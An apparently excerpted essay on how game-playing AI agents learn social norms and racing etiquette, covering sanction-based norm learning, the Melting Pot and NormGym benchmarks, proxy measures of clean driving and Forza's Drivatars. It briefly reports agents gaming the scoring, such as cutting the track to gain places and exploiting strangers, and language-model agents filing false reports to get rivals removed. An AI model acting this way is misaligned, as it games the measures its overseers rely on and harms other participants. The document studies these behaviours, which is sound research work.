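Copying ignores other players' reactions, which carry information about what is acceptable. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from these reactions. In their games, agents can zap each other with a beam. When one agent has another in range, zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent gets a record of all these events, including those it wasn't involved in.

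Each agent trains a classifier on this record. Given what the agent with the beam saw, $c$, the classifier outputs $\Psi(c)$, an estimate of whether the group would punish. Its loss has the same form as the cloning objective, but it predicts people's reactions instead of their play. The agent then receives an extra reward whenever it zaps someone:

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if } \Psi(c)\ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if } \Psi(c)<0.5\end{cases}$$

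An agent gets no extra reward for not zapping others and no direct reward for obeying the norm. Agents learn to obey because others zap them when they don't. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. If a marked agent is zapped again, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

Because punishment is rare, a plain classifier might learn to predict that it never happens. Vinitsky and colleagues gave punished and unpunished events equal weight in training. Suppose that 5 per cent of passes in a race are lunges, that lunges draw a complaint 10 per cent of the time, and that other passes draw one 1 per cent of the time. A plain classifier would give lunges a score of 0.10, well below the threshold for misconduct. With equal weights, lunges would score 0.88 and other passes 0.41, so the agent would treat only lunges as misconduct.

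The first test was *Allelopathic Harvest*, a game in which 16 agents eat and replant berries of three colours. Berries grow faster when more of them share a colour, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. But half of the agents get double points for red and the other half for green, and all of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In 20 runs, groups with the classifier converged further on a single colour than ordinary reinforcement learners and scored higher, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. They didn't zap more often overall, so the gain must have come from whom they zapped. The classifier gave a similar benefit in 10 runs of a second game, about cleaning up two kinds of pollution, though there the agents zapped more often.

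Some groups settled on blue, a colour that no agent preferred. If a few agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who didn't plant, the classifier learned this pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) connects experiments like this to correlated equilibrium, a game theory concept in which players coordinate on a shared signal and none gains by deviating alone. A group can get stuck on a bad convention this way. For example, players in an online lobby may all dislike the shoving, but anyone who stops alone loses places.

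Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the design with parts removed. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, the groups' earnings rose early and then fell back. This may be because once everyone stops misbehaving, the classifier gets no more examples of misconduct and loses the ability to recognize it. The researchers avoided the decline by freezing the classifier partway through training. A game agent with a frozen classifier would keep applying the standards of the period in which it learned, much like a clone.

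The setting also made offenders easy to identify. Agents changed colour according to what they had last planted, so a single image was enough, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifier depends on such a visible cue. A car's appearance doesn't show that it squeezed another car into a wall half a lap ago. Zapping also helped agents win contested berries, and the record doesn't separate self-interested zaps from those meant to punish offenders. Online players who vote to remove a rival for being too fast would contaminate the data in the same way.

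### Punishment has to be dependable

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents learn to obey a rule whose purpose they can't see. The researchers trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry.

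The experiment had three conditions. In the first, there were no rules, and agents had to discover the poisonous berry for themselves. The second had an "important rule", under which any agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others. A shooter lost 20 points for zapping an unmarked agent, and the target lost 35, but the shooter gained a net 15 for zapping a marked one. The third condition added a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

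Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison because its effect was too delayed. With the important rule, they learned to avoid it, and the groups earned more in total despite the rewards lost to enforcement. Adding the silly rule helped further for a while. Groups with both rules earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

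The explanation is that agents have to learn to punish before others can learn to obey. Chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, so the second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise on. Eating a harmless taboo berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35, so if nothing else matters, doing so raises the expected score whenever the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11 per cent. Until the others can punish more reliably than that, an agent that learns from rewards has no reason to follow the rule.

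This is a serious problem for learning etiquette in real games, where offenders often go unpunished. An agent can't learn a rule quickly if enforcement seems as inconsistent as some drivers thought it was at the Nürburgring. It also learns nothing about misconduct that nobody notices, and it has no reason to behave when it can predict that nobody will notice.

Köster and colleagues' program marked every offender immediately and rewarded the other agents for punishing them, so no offence went undetected. The researchers chose the taboos themselves, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce and obey a norm, but not how they discover one. They also warn that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society.

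### Joining an unfamiliar group

An agent that has learned its own group's conventions may do badly among strangers. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of test games, measures this. Researchers may train agents in a game's world as much as they like, but the test adds players the agents have never met (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). In "visitor mode" the strangers are the majority, and many of these tests check whether a newcomer can observe their conventions and follow them without retraining. The first version had 21 games and about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests.

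The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, excluding the other players' reward. An agent that does well by exploiting strangers can therefore score highly. The other players' reward is only a secondary measure, though it is more relevant to judging conduct. The two measures can rank agents differently. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their group's shared reward and others to maximise their own. The selfish agents scored higher on average, but strangers earned more on average when playing with the prosocial ones. Many prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training and became easy to exploit, as Sophy's engineers feared their timid early agents would be. But in a game about cleaning a shared river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

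Another test fills every place in the game with copies of the same agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In racing, this would expose an agent that relies on late lunges.

Small grid worlds leave out most of what makes racing etiquette hard. Agents in Melting Pot move one square at a time and see an area of 11 by 11 squares. A rival either occupies a square or doesn't, so there is no equivalent of leaving a car's width at 250 km/h, or of a move that becomes unfair because it comes a tenth of a second too late. The strangers in the tests are trained programs, which don't take offence. Still, agents in grid worlds can behave as people do. According to Köster and colleagues' summary on DeepMind's website, agents in an earlier river-cleaning experiment settled on taking turns, as human players of the same game did, although other solutions were available.

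### Newcomers who have to work out the rules

Recent work has moved to language models and to norms that agents can't know beforehand. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues place a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public place with 5 to 9 scripted characters. The community has a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer writes down what it believes the norm is and then has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

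| Newcomer | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Best human attempt for each norm | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best agent trained by reinforcement learning alone | 12.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol does well when told the norm, so most of its trouble is in working the norm out. The human score shows that the tasks are solvable, but it probably overstates how well a typical person would do, because the table counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. The agents trained by reinforcement learning practised for a million steps on each norm, yet their score still fell to 2 per cent in rooms with a new layout, which suggests they had memorised places to avoid.

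The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their stated beliefs improved less after they saw others get a red X, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it must keep away from characters of another group. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. The human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent, but barely changed how it responded to other characters' behaviour.

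If this weakness carries over to games, an agent would have to offend before it learned, and other players would pay for its lessons.

Two other projects from 2026 study norms that agents don't have to discover. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents compete under norms written in their prompts and can report each other, and a reported agent can lose its place and all later rewards. In the simplest version, every report leads to removal, which encourages false reports because one agent's loss is another's gain. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compares two reinforcement learners in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. The one that received extra rewards for conduct such as being predictable coordinated better than the one trained only on the task. This is evidence against the idea that manners emerge from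 training for success alone, though the designers chose which manners to reward.

Li and colleagues note that, for simplicity, the norm in their test never changes, the other characters follow scripts, and every sanction is public and immediate. Sanctions in racing are often neither public nor immediate. Francesco Bertani was disqualified 11 days after his race, and an agent learning from that would have to work out which moment of the race had caused it. Köster and colleagues' agents couldn't connect a poisoned berry to an effect that came 100 steps later.

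## Whether counted measures agree with human judges

Researchers who compare racing agents need results from more races than stewards could watch. The evaluation of Sony's camera-based agent, for example, took 500 races per policy. Most researchers therefore replace human verdicts on conduct with proxy measures, quantities a computer can count. A good proxy would rank agents, or pick out incidents, much as experienced judges do. Most researchers who use proxies assume that theirs do this, without testing it.

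### Contact counts in racing

In their ablations, Wurman and colleagues counted questionable collisions. This count is closer to a steward's view than a total of all contact, because it leaves out touches that no steward would act on. It also roughly agreed with human judges, since it rose when the team removed collision penalties, and the judges objected to the same agents. But that check compared very aggressive agents with a fairly polite one. A count can pass it and still be useless for choosing between two agents that both drive well, which was the choice the engineers faced at the end of development.

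Later Sony papers use car collision time, the total time an agent's car spends touching other cars. By this measure, a driver who rubs doors with a rival for three seconds on a straight, harming neither car, scores fifteen times worse than one who taps a rival for a fifth of a second and spins him into a wall. The total also includes contact that other drivers caused, and it leaves out blocking, crowding and late lunges that don't end in contact.

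*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* reports, from each training run, the policy with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in collisions than a human champion, Mikail Hizal, did in his worst trial. Hizal drove three trials on each track, and the researchers restarted any trial in which he lost control and spun. At Sarthe, the agent beat most of Hizal's results but spent longer in contact with rivals than he did.

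The paper attributes the camera-based agent's extra contact to randomness in the game, since cars that start from identical positions can be in very different places after the first corner, where most collisions happen. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sophy faced the same randomness and had a lower collision time, which the paper explains by its precise information about other cars. The camera-based agent may judge gaps less well in a crowd. A steward watching the first corner could have determined how much of the extra contact was the agent's fault, but the researchers had only the total.

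Researchers who study ordinary road driving try to count only the collisions an agent causes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) counts a collision against an agent if the other vehicle was in front of it at impact and its own velocity pointed towards that vehicle, which excludes cases where someone ran into its back or side. The paper also grades each collision by how much the impact changed the agent's velocity, which separates a parking-lot tap from a serious crash. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts a collision against an agent if it drove into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, or if it was hit from behind while changing lanes.

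These rules would improve on collision time in the door-rubbing example, but they don't transfer easily to racing, where there are no lanes. A driver who squeezes a rival into the wall may escape blame under the first paper's rule, because the rival is beside him and not in front.

### Rewards written by a language model

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, relied on proxies to judge agents whose rewards a language model had written. They gave the model a deliberately vague goal, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their system then worked in rounds:

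1. OpenAI's gpt-4o received the goal and a list of variables describing the cars and the track, but no code for the game's physics. It described a set of reward components in English, then wrote them as Python code with a weight for each. The system produced ten reward functions this way in every round.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with preferences collected in earlier rounds.
3. Reinforcement learning trained an agent on each of the five for 300 epochs, a fifth of the training that a finished Sophy gets.
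4. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, compared every pair of agents and chose the better one, and a statistical model turned the ten choices into a ranking.
5. One of the authors watched the top agent and wrote comments on it. These went into the next round's prompt, along with the agent's reward function and training record.

After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for the full 1,500 epochs.

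All 200 reward functions analysed had one term to discourage collisions and another to discourage leaving the track, and 59 per cent rewarded clean overtaking. None of the ten most common types of term dealt with blocking, crowding or giving back a place won unfairly. Given the word "sportsmanship", the language model produced much the same list of terms as Sophy's engineers, so the proxies and the rewards had the same gaps.

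To score the finished agents, the researchers started each one last in a four-lap race against 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. They ran 100 races and kept the middle half of the results. They measured car collision time. They also measured course-out time, the total time spent off the legal racing area, because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. They trained Sophy five times and set the limits at the longest collision time and the longest course-out time among those runs. They scored any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

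| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs with a better average place than Sophy | Best run's average distance to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full system, with a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| Sophy | all, by definition | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

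The result is impressive as engineering, since a one-line goal and a few rounds of comments sometimes produced an agent that finished ahead of Sophy, but it is weaker evidence about manners. The two limits can come from different Sophy runs, so an agent can pass while being as rough as the roughest run and as careless about track limits as the most careless one. An agent also gets no credit for staying well inside the limits.

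Chance also plays a large part. A sixth Sophy trained in the same way would have a one-in-six chance of exceeding the collision limit, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the worst. If the ten agents from the full system had the same distribution of collision times as Sophy, all ten would stay within the limit with probability 5/15, or one in three. That all ten did so therefore doesn't show that they drove more cleanly than Sophy.

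The human comments seem to have mattered a great deal, because only three runs stayed within the limits when a language model wrote the comments instead. However, the researchers had told that model to describe the driving without saying whether it was good or bad. A model allowed to criticise might have done better.

### How well the model's choices matched people's

Ma and colleagues compared the model's choices between agents with human choices. Ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 each judged 20 to 30 pairs of agents without knowing the model's choice, and at least two people judged every pair. The human judges agreed with each other on 78.5 per cent of pairs, and the model agreed with them on 74.1 per cent. Its agreement with people was 71.5 per cent when it had driving data but no video, and 63.0 per cent when it had video alone.

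The researchers suggest treating the human figure as an upper bound for the model, but that isn't quite right. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each person finds it independently with probability $a$. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.785,$$

which gives $a\approx 0.88$. A perfect judge would therefore agree with individual people 88 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the model found the correct answer about 82 per cent of the time.

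These people were choosing the better agent overall, given a goal that included winning. Both the people and the model would often pick a fast agent, so their agreement may be due more to speed than to sportsmanship. The experiment also didn't test whether people preferred agents with less collision time. A direct test would pair agents that finished in similar places and have people judge only which car had raced more fairly.

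### Testing whether a reward ranks races as people do

The filter in this system used a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced to measure how closely a reward function follows a person's preferences. A trajectory is a record of one stretch of play. A person compares pairs of trajectories, the reward function scores the same trajectories, and the coefficient is

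$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Without ties, it is $P-Q$ divided by the number of pairs.

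In the paper's driving example, a safe journey scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected score of $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, but agrees with the reward function on the other five comparisons. With five agreements and one disagreement, the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

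The same calculation could test a proxy. Stewards would compare pairs of replays, and researchers would check how often the steward's choice was the car with less collision time. This wouldn't require training an agent, but it does take a fair number of judgements. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient predicted which reward functions would produce better agents only after about 100 preferences. Their filter never had more than 30 preferences, and they concluded that it probably contributed little.

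Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft on a pad, and tried to match an expert's preferences. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups had only six and five people, and one person produced all the successes in the group of five.

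In the individual results, a higher coefficient did not always mean a better agent. Agents trained on one participant's weights, which had a coefficient of 0.68, never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another's, which had 0.62, always did. Lunar Lander's standard reward function also had a coefficient of 0.62 and a perfect landing rate. The coefficient tests a reward function on trajectories that already exist, but training pushes an agent towards whatever scores best, including behaviour that nobody has compared. Sophy's hand-written blame rules failed for the same reason.

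### Learning aggressive and timid driving

Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to agree with people's preferences as closely as possible. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function, so that ordinary training methods could improve it, and minimised

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G)\big],$$

where $\Delta G$ is the difference in total reward between two trajectories, $y$ is 1 or −1 depending on which one the person preferred, and $\alpha$ determines how sharply the function changes around zero. A pair that the reward function gets badly wrong has little influence on training, because $\tanh$ is nearly flat far from zero. That is useful if some labels are mistakes, as a steward's verdicts may be. The paper proves that mislabelled pairs don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. The proof assumes that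 some available reward function fits all the correct labels and that $\alpha$ grows without limit, whereas the experiments set it to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues collected 79 Gran Turismo 7 races from an agent with adjustable driving styles. The agent's aggressiveness depends on the size of a penalty region around each opponent, which a user can change after training (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026, *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*). Muslimani and colleagues ranked the races from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 preferences, and used these to learn weights for overtaking and collisions. They then trained new agents on the learned weights and compared them with agents trained on the default weights. All agents started last in a field of 20 cars, and a final place of 0 means first.

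| Agents | Collisions | Off-track instances | Overtaking attempts | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned aggressive reward | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Default reward, most aggressive policies | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Learned timid reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
| Default reward, most timid policies | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.0 |

The aggressive agents hit rivals far more often than the default ones but didn't attempt more passes or finish higher. The default reward appears twice because the researchers picked the saved policies that best fitted each style. That choice alone changed the default reward's collision count from 9.3 to 4.4, so reported counts depend heavily on which policies the researchers select.

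The aggressive reward had a coefficient of 0.77, but the timid one had about −0.27, so it disagreed with the preferences more often than it agreed. The researchers had restricted both weights to between 0 and 15, so training could stop rewarding overtaking but couldn't penalise it. Other rewards, such as the one for progress along the track, may have kept favouring the faster and more aggressive car. The timid reward still produced timid agents despite its low coefficient. Since a high coefficient hadn't guaranteed the intended behaviour in Lunar Lander, the coefficient didn't reliably predict whether agents would behave as intended.

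The paper describes its rankings in two ways, so it is unclear how far the results reflect human opinion. The main text says the researchers ranked races by indicators such as collisions and off-track instances, while the appendix says experts judged the videos without that data. If the indicators determined the rankings, the high coefficient mainly shows that one count predicts another.

Sportsmanship is also harder to rank than aggression, because the best conduct lies between timid and reckless. Suppose judges compare three agents with 1, 9 and 24 collisions. They prefer the one with 9, because it races hard without ramming, followed by the timid one with 1. Ranking the agents by fewest collisions gets one of the three pairs wrong, for a coefficient of 0.33. The coefficient could easily be lower if all the agents were well-behaved.

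### Automatic penalties for human players

Game companies use similar counts to judge human players, who complain when they think a count is wrong. TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7’s penalty system is still fundamentally broken* describes a last lap at Suzuka in which the writer approached a tight chicane with one car ahead of him and another behind. The car behind braked too late and pushed him into the car in front, which spun off. The game gave him a three-second penalty and did not penalise the driver behind. The article also describes drivers who were penalised for hitting a barrier or cutting a corner after someone else had pushed them there. One player's account can't show how often such mistakes happen.

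The road-driving rules would make the same mistake at Suzuka, because the writer was moving towards a car in front of him. A rule could check whether someone had hit him in the previous half second, but then a driver who felt a light tap could ram the car ahead without penalty. Course-out time has a similar flaw, since it goes up when a rival pushes an agent off the track.

iRacing, a subscription racing simulator, avoids the problem by not assigning blame. Drivers get incident points for leaving the track, losing control or hitting something, with the most for heavy contact with another car. Both drivers in a collision get points. A safety rating then compares a driver's incident points with the number of corners driven.

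A rating that counts collisions regardless of fault can be unfair in single races and still rank drivers sensibly over many. Suppose other drivers hit everyone about once a race, while a careful driver causes 0.2 collisions a race and a reckless one causes 2. Their totals are 1.2 and 3 collisions a race, so the careful driver still ranks higher. But like other counts, the rating overrates drivers who hang back. Kotaku Australia complained that the sportsmanship grade in Gran Turismo Sport encouraged overly safe driving.

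### Player juries

Some companies have asked players to judge each other, which also produces the labelled cases that Sophy's engineers lacked. From 2011 to 2014, Riot Games ran the Tribunal for its team game League of Legends. Players read a reported player's chat logs and match statistics, then voted to punish or pardon. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, Valve's Overwatch system showed experienced players a replay with the suspect's name hidden and asked whether the suspect had cheated or griefed.

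Several reviewers are better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 88 per cent of the time, as estimated from the Gran Turismo comparisons, a majority of three is right about 96 per cent of the time. But their mistakes may not be independent, because players in one community share its habits.

Juries also see only reported cases, so misconduct is much more common in their files than in ordinary play. A program trained or tested on those files may seem more reliable than it would be in a normal race.

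### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose stewards review 100 contacts and penalise 10. A proxy flags 20 of the 100, including 8 of those 10.

| | Stewards penalise | Stewards don't penalise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Proxy doesn't flag | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The proxy and the stewards agree on 86 contacts. That sounds good, but a program that never flagged anything would agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce, given how often each side penalises:

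$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

By chance, both would penalise in $0.1\times0.2=2$ per cent of cases and neither would in $0.9\times0.8=72$ per cent, so $p_e=0.74$. Kappa is therefore $0.12/0.26\approx0.46$, compared with 0 for the program that never flags anything. The proxy catches most of what stewards penalise, but 12 of its 20 flags are false alarms.

Kappa also depends on how well the drivers behave. Suppose the same proxy, with the same error rates, is applied to cleaner drivers, and stewards would penalise only 2 of every 100 contacts. Raw agreement is still about 87 per cent, but kappa falls to 0.16 and only about one flag in nine is correct. A proxy that worked on rough early agents can therefore become nearly useless as agents improve.

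The same correction applies to the comparisons of Gran Turismo agents. With two choices, chance agreement is 50 per cent if people and the model each choose either agent equally often. Kappa is then 0.57 between two people, 0.48 between the model and people, and 0.26 for the model with video alone. Researchers also need a kappa for agreement between panels of stewards, because a proxy with a kappa of 0.46 would look quite good if two panels only reached 0.5 with each other. To measure this, several panels would have to judge the same replays separately.

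### How many races a comparison needs

Even a perfect judge needs enough races to tell agents apart, because penalties are rare. Suppose one agent averages one penalty a race and another averages two, and that penalties occur independently at these rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}=7.84\times\frac{1+2}{1^2}\approx 24$$

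races, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average penalties per race. Sophy's events in 2021 had three races each. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.2 penalties a race, each agent needs about 236 races. Real races probably need more than the formula suggests, because one chaotic start can bring several penalties at once. If that doubles the variance, the original comparison takes nearly 50 races a side.

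The best argument for counting contacts is that it takes few races to distinguish two agents. If they average 10 and 20 contacts a race, three races each are enough. The count is precise, but it measures only contact, and the agent with more contacts may not be the one stewards would penalise more often.

Researchers could have stewards review every contact the proxy flags and a random sample of the rest. For the 100 contacts above, stewards would review the 20 flagged ones and 20 of the other 80, or 40 instead of 100. The sample would miss both offences among those 80 more than half the time, so researchers would have to pool many races to estimate how many offences the proxy misses. Stewards would also have to watch some stretches of racing without contact to catch blocking and crowding.

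## Whether imitation alone transmits etiquette

Several released games contain opponents that copy real people, and developers and players have described how these opponents behave. The longest-running example is Microsoft's racing series Forza. From 2005 until 2023, its main series modelled computer-controlled opponents on real players and called them Drivatars, short for driving avatars. Turn 10 Studios, which makes the main series, has explained the method mainly in interviews and promotional posts. These give no collision rates, so the evidence about the opponents' conduct comes from developers' admissions, press reports and players' complaints.

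### How a Drivatar learned

The idea for Forza's Drivatars came from Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Computer scientists there were trying to get a program to recognise a Formula 1 driver from the way he took corners, according to Ars Technica's *War Stories* (2020), which reports an interview with Forza's creative director, Dan Greenawalt. The first Drivatars used a neural network to record a player's racing lines and driving characteristics, and stored the result on the console. Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2* explains that the system applied this data to a given course and fed it through a virtual controller, so the Drivatar drove a car with the game's full physics.

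Forza Motorsport 5, released with the Xbox One in 2013, moved the learning to Microsoft's servers. Greenawalt recalls receiving millions of laps within about a week. Players' Drivatars now raced in other people's games while the players were offline.

In an interview excerpted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 interview*, Greenawalt used brake-checking to explain how the Drivatar system learned from players. A driver who brake-checks hits the brakes with a rival close behind, usually to make the rival back off or crash. The system could learn this behavior without having a concept of it. If, say, 300,000 of a million players did it, the system learned where they did it, in which cars, with which other cars around them, and whether they did it to friends. Individual players still had to train their own Drivatars to do it.

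The figures were hypothetical, but Greenawalt presented brake-checking, which many drivers would call dirty, as an example of "race craft". The system would have learned both brake-checking and leaving a rival room by copying whatever was common, whether or not anyone objected to it.

Modelling each player separately avoids one weakness of an ordinary clone, which spreads a few drivers' bad habits across all its races. Each Drivatar should drive as cleanly or as dirtily as its player. However, a Drivatar can appear in thousands of races in the same evening, so a dirty player's habits can still reach far more races than he could drive himself.

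### What players taught it

Drivatars learned to cut corners from players, according to Greenawalt, who told OXM UK that they learned where to do it and how to do it "appropriately" (quoted in ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*). He also said that fast drivers tend to be "cleaner" and to cut corners more. By "cleaner" he seems to have meant tidier, since cutting a corner to gain time is an offence in most racing. Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive* (2023) blames the earlier games' lack of consequences for cutting corners and knocking other cars off the track. If so, the Drivatars learned habits that the games had not penalised.

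They also learned rougher habits. Xbox Wire, promoting the variety of driving styles, mentioned that some opponents might bounce off the player's car in tight turns, which a steward would probably penalise. According to Ars Technica, the computer-controlled cars in some single-player races tried to wreck the human at every opportunity.

The system's aggressive driving may come partly from the races it learned from. Ars Technica reports that people drive much more aggressively against computer-controlled cars than against other people. A player who would give a stranger room online may shove a Drivatar aside because nobody is upset by it. A system that learns from such races copies how people treat machines and then drives the same way against people.

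Copying can also amplify the problem. Suppose players shove Drivatars $b$ times a race unprovoked and also return a fraction $k$ of the shoves they receive. If each generation of Drivatars shoves as often as players did in the generation before, the rate settles at

$$\frac{b}{1-k}$$

shoves per race. With one unprovoked shove every two races ($b=0.5$), the rate settles at 1 per race if players return half the shoves and at 5 if they return nine in ten. Learning only from races between people would break the loop.

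Players' habits could also carry over from one game to another. Greenawalt says in Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing* that the team could use millions of data points from Forza 5 and Forza Horizon 2 in Forza Motorsport 6. Players drive across fields in the open-world Forza Horizon 2, and Xbox Wire says its Drivatars favored aggression and shortcuts over precise braking. Driving that suits that game would be bad manners on a circuit.

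Greenawalt gave OXM UK another explanation for the collisions. "We didn't train it to run into you," he said, adding that players had usually cut in front of the car and slammed on the brakes. This is plausible, and it suggests another limit of copying. Two clean drivers may prefer different lines through a corner, and copies that each follow their owner's usual line can collide where the lines cross. The drivers would adjust to each other, so a Drivatar has to copy those adjustments as well as the line.

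### Filters and limits on aggression

Turn 10 had expected some players to misbehave. Brian Ekberg, Forza's community manager, told Siliconera that the Drivatar would stop recording if a player drove against the traffic. Greenawalt said it couldn't record doughnuts either. A program can detect both from the car's own movement. Brake-checking and deliberate ramming are much harder to filter out because one looks like ordinary braking and the other like a misjudged corner.

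By Forza Motorsport 6, players could limit the Drivatars' aggression, but they disagreed about what the setting did. In the forum thread *Is there any word on the Drivatar aggression setting?*, one player proposes testing it by turning the limit on, taking the lead at the Nürburgring and parking across the hairpin. He says the Drivatars pile up and stop because they never leave a single line. With the limit off, he found that they tried to avoid collisions, except for Drivatars whose owners behaved badly. He adds that his few friends who dive into corners have Drivatars that do the same. Another player always left the limit on and liked that the cars drove as if he weren't there.

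Two forum posts are weak evidence, but both describe cars that barely react to the player. The setting may have reduced ramming by reducing all interaction, much as heavy collision penalties made early versions of Sophy keep away from other cars.

Dexerto's *Forza developers reveal how they make super realistic AI drivers*, a summary of the Ars Technica interview, says that Drivatars of people outside a player's circle of friends could not deliberately hit that player's car, even if their owners drove that way. This restraint came from a rule the developers added, as they combined learned behaviour with hand-written instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". Treating friends differently makes sense, because friends who ram each other for fun have in effect agreed to it and strangers haven't.

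Some players wanted Drivatars to keep their owners' rudeness. One writes in the thread *Drivatar tech and behavior* that his nephew's Drivatar ought to ram him at the first chance, but the system had removed the "sharp edges" of the boy's character and left something not much like him. When an owner drives badly, developers have to choose between copying the owner accurately and giving other players a considerate opponent.

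### Racing without human examples

Turn 10 announced in *AI opponents in Forza Motorsport* (Esaki, 2023) that Drivatars would no longer replicate friends' driving, though they would still use friends' cars and names. Chris Esaki, the game's creative director, said this was partly to reduce aggressive driving. In a broadcast quoted by Gamer Matters, he said the team had "ripped it all out". He explained that if a player drove "like a little hooligan", the game reproduced it and other people had to race unsafe drivers.

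This is the clearest evidence against relying on imitation alone, because the developer had the data and had already tried filters and limits. However, Esaki was promoting the replacement, and he also wanted opponents that could match the fastest human players without artificial help. In the broadcast's side-by-side comparison, the new system lapped one track 13 seconds faster than the hardest opponents in the previous game.

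The new Drivatars used a controller to operate the throttle, brakes and steering, and a driving line for the controller to follow. The computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line. One player replied that the real test would be the first corner at the Nürburgring, Monza and Spa with other cars on the track.

Turn 10 Studios said in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) that Drivatars in traffic often left their practised line to look for another, and sometimes collided, drove off the track or merged awkwardly when they returned to the first. Even without bad examples to copy, practice at lapping quickly had not taught the cars how to share a corner. The update trained them on several lines so that they could race side by side.

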